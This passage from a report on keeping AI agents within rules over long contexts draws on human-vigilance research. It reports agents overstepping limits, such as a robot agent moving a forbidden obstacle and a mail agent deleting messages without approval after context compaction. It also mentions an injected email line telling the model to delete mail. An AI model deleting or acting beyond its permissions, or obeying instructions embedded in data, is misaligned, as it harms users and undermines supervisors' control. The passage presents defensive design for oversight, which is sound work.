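| Completed the task without moving the obstacle | 18.8 | 78.1 |

Xu and colleagues argue that a rule in the prompt loses influence as the context fills with tens of thousands of tokens. They did not vary context length, so they did not test that explanation. The agents may instead have remembered the rule but had trouble turning it into a safe route. The results support outside checks in either case.

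Part of the improvement came from help with planning. An earlier system, AEGIS, corrected unsafe movements without proposing a new route. On the two-stage tasks, it raised the share of collision-free runs from 16.5% to 59.8%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. A limit that only blocks actions can therefore prevent useful work, so the agent needs another way to proceed. The checks also depend on correct measurements. The obstacle still moved in 8% of runs.

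### A rule for sorting mail

Suppose an agent sorts 400 emails averaging 500 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in total. A person supervises it for two hours, and the rule is "delete nothing without approval".

The most important place for this rule is the mail system's permissions. The agent should be able to label messages and propose deletions but not delete anything. A separate program deletes only messages on a list the supervisor has approved. A reply such as "continue" adds nothing to that list, so it cannot trigger the unapproved deletions that Wang and colleagues saw after compaction. The restriction must also cover indirect methods, such as creating a filter that deletes mail automatically. When the program blocks a deletion, it should return an instruction to propose the deletion instead, so that the agent can keep working.

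The rule should still be in the context, because an agent that knows it will plan for the approval step instead of repeatedly trying forbidden actions. The permanent copy belongs in the system message, which the software should exempt from compaction. That copy may not be enough in a single long session, because Veseli and colleagues saw the advantage of information at the start fade once the input filled half the context window. A session of 200,000 tokens fills a fifth of a million-token window but 78% of a 256,000-token window.

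Dividing the mail into 20 calls of about 10,000 tokens, each with 20 emails, is safer. Each call should have the standing rule in the system message, then the emails, then the request to propose deletions with the rule repeated. Repeating the rule puts it close to where the model applies it and after any email containing a sentence such as "delete this after reading", which the model could otherwise treat as a later, conflicting instruction. Emails from the same conversation should stay in one call, and every call should include a short list of the supervisor's decisions, such as "keep everything from the school".

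The supervisor should see the rule on the approval screen, next to the messages it concerns and a statement of what deletion will do, rather than only in a briefing at the start. The screen should wait for an answer, because a supervisor who had to catch mistakes in a continuous stream would be in much the same position as Mackworth's observers.

Suppose the agent proposes 120 deletions, of which four are mistakes. Only about 3% of the deletions are wrong, so if the supervisor reviews them all together, the ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would catch only 25% of the mistakes. If software identifies 100 routine deletions, such as old advertisements, and the remaining 20 include all four mistakes, the supervisor can approve the routine ones as a group and examine the other 20 individually. A fifth of those 20 are wrong, so the same observer would catch 62% of the mistakes. The software will sometimes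 misjudge which messages are routine, so deleted mail should stay recoverable for 30 days.

Two hours of review could be split into four half-hour spells with three ten-minute breaks, taking two and a half hours in all. The evidence from baggage screening does not show that these breaks are essential when the screen doesn't advance until the reviewer responds. But they have little downside here, because the agent can keep sorting while the supervisor rests, and nothing is deleted until the supervisor returns.

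The software could also add one false proposal every half-hour, such as deleting a tax notice, and tell the supervisor immediately afterwards that it was a test. The tests should cover different kinds of important mail, because people may not get better at finding kinds they never see. Four tests are too few to judge the supervisor, because someone who catches three could have a true hit rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Reaching 100 tests would take 25 four-test sessions. The supervisor should also know that they can't infer anything about the other messages on the screen from passing a test.

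### Which measures transfer

| Measure | People | Models | What transfers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter spells of work | Rest can restore detection | A fresh, short context helps, but idle time does not | The schedule, but not the reason it works | People: strong on the clock test, mixed in baggage screening. Models: good, though it varies by task |
| Warning or rule at the moment of action | Makes delay and brief lapses less harmful | Puts the rule close to its use | Yes, if reminders are specific and infrequent | People: moderate. Models: strong for restating a specific rule |
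| Rule only at the start | People may not act on it later | Useful in a protected system message, but later text can override it | Little | People: limited. Models: moderate, with large differences between models |
| Question after long documents | No close counterpart | Often improves answers | No | Moderate, partly from developers' own tests |
| Repeating the whole prompt | No close counterpart | Lets the second copy draw on all of the first | No | Strong without reasoning, weak with it |
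| Inserted test targets | Improve detection of similar targets | Can measure errors, but no evidence that they improve later work | Measurement only | People: good in the laboratory, good at airports for measurement |
| Removing distractions | Fewer routine approvals make wrong ones less rare | Less competing text makes the needed fact easier to use | The practice, but not the reason it works | People: indirect. Models: strong for contradictory text in small models |
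| Limit enforced by separate software | Works even if the supervisor misses the action | Works even if the model ignores or loses the rule | Yes | Strong for rules a program can check, weak for rules that need judgement |
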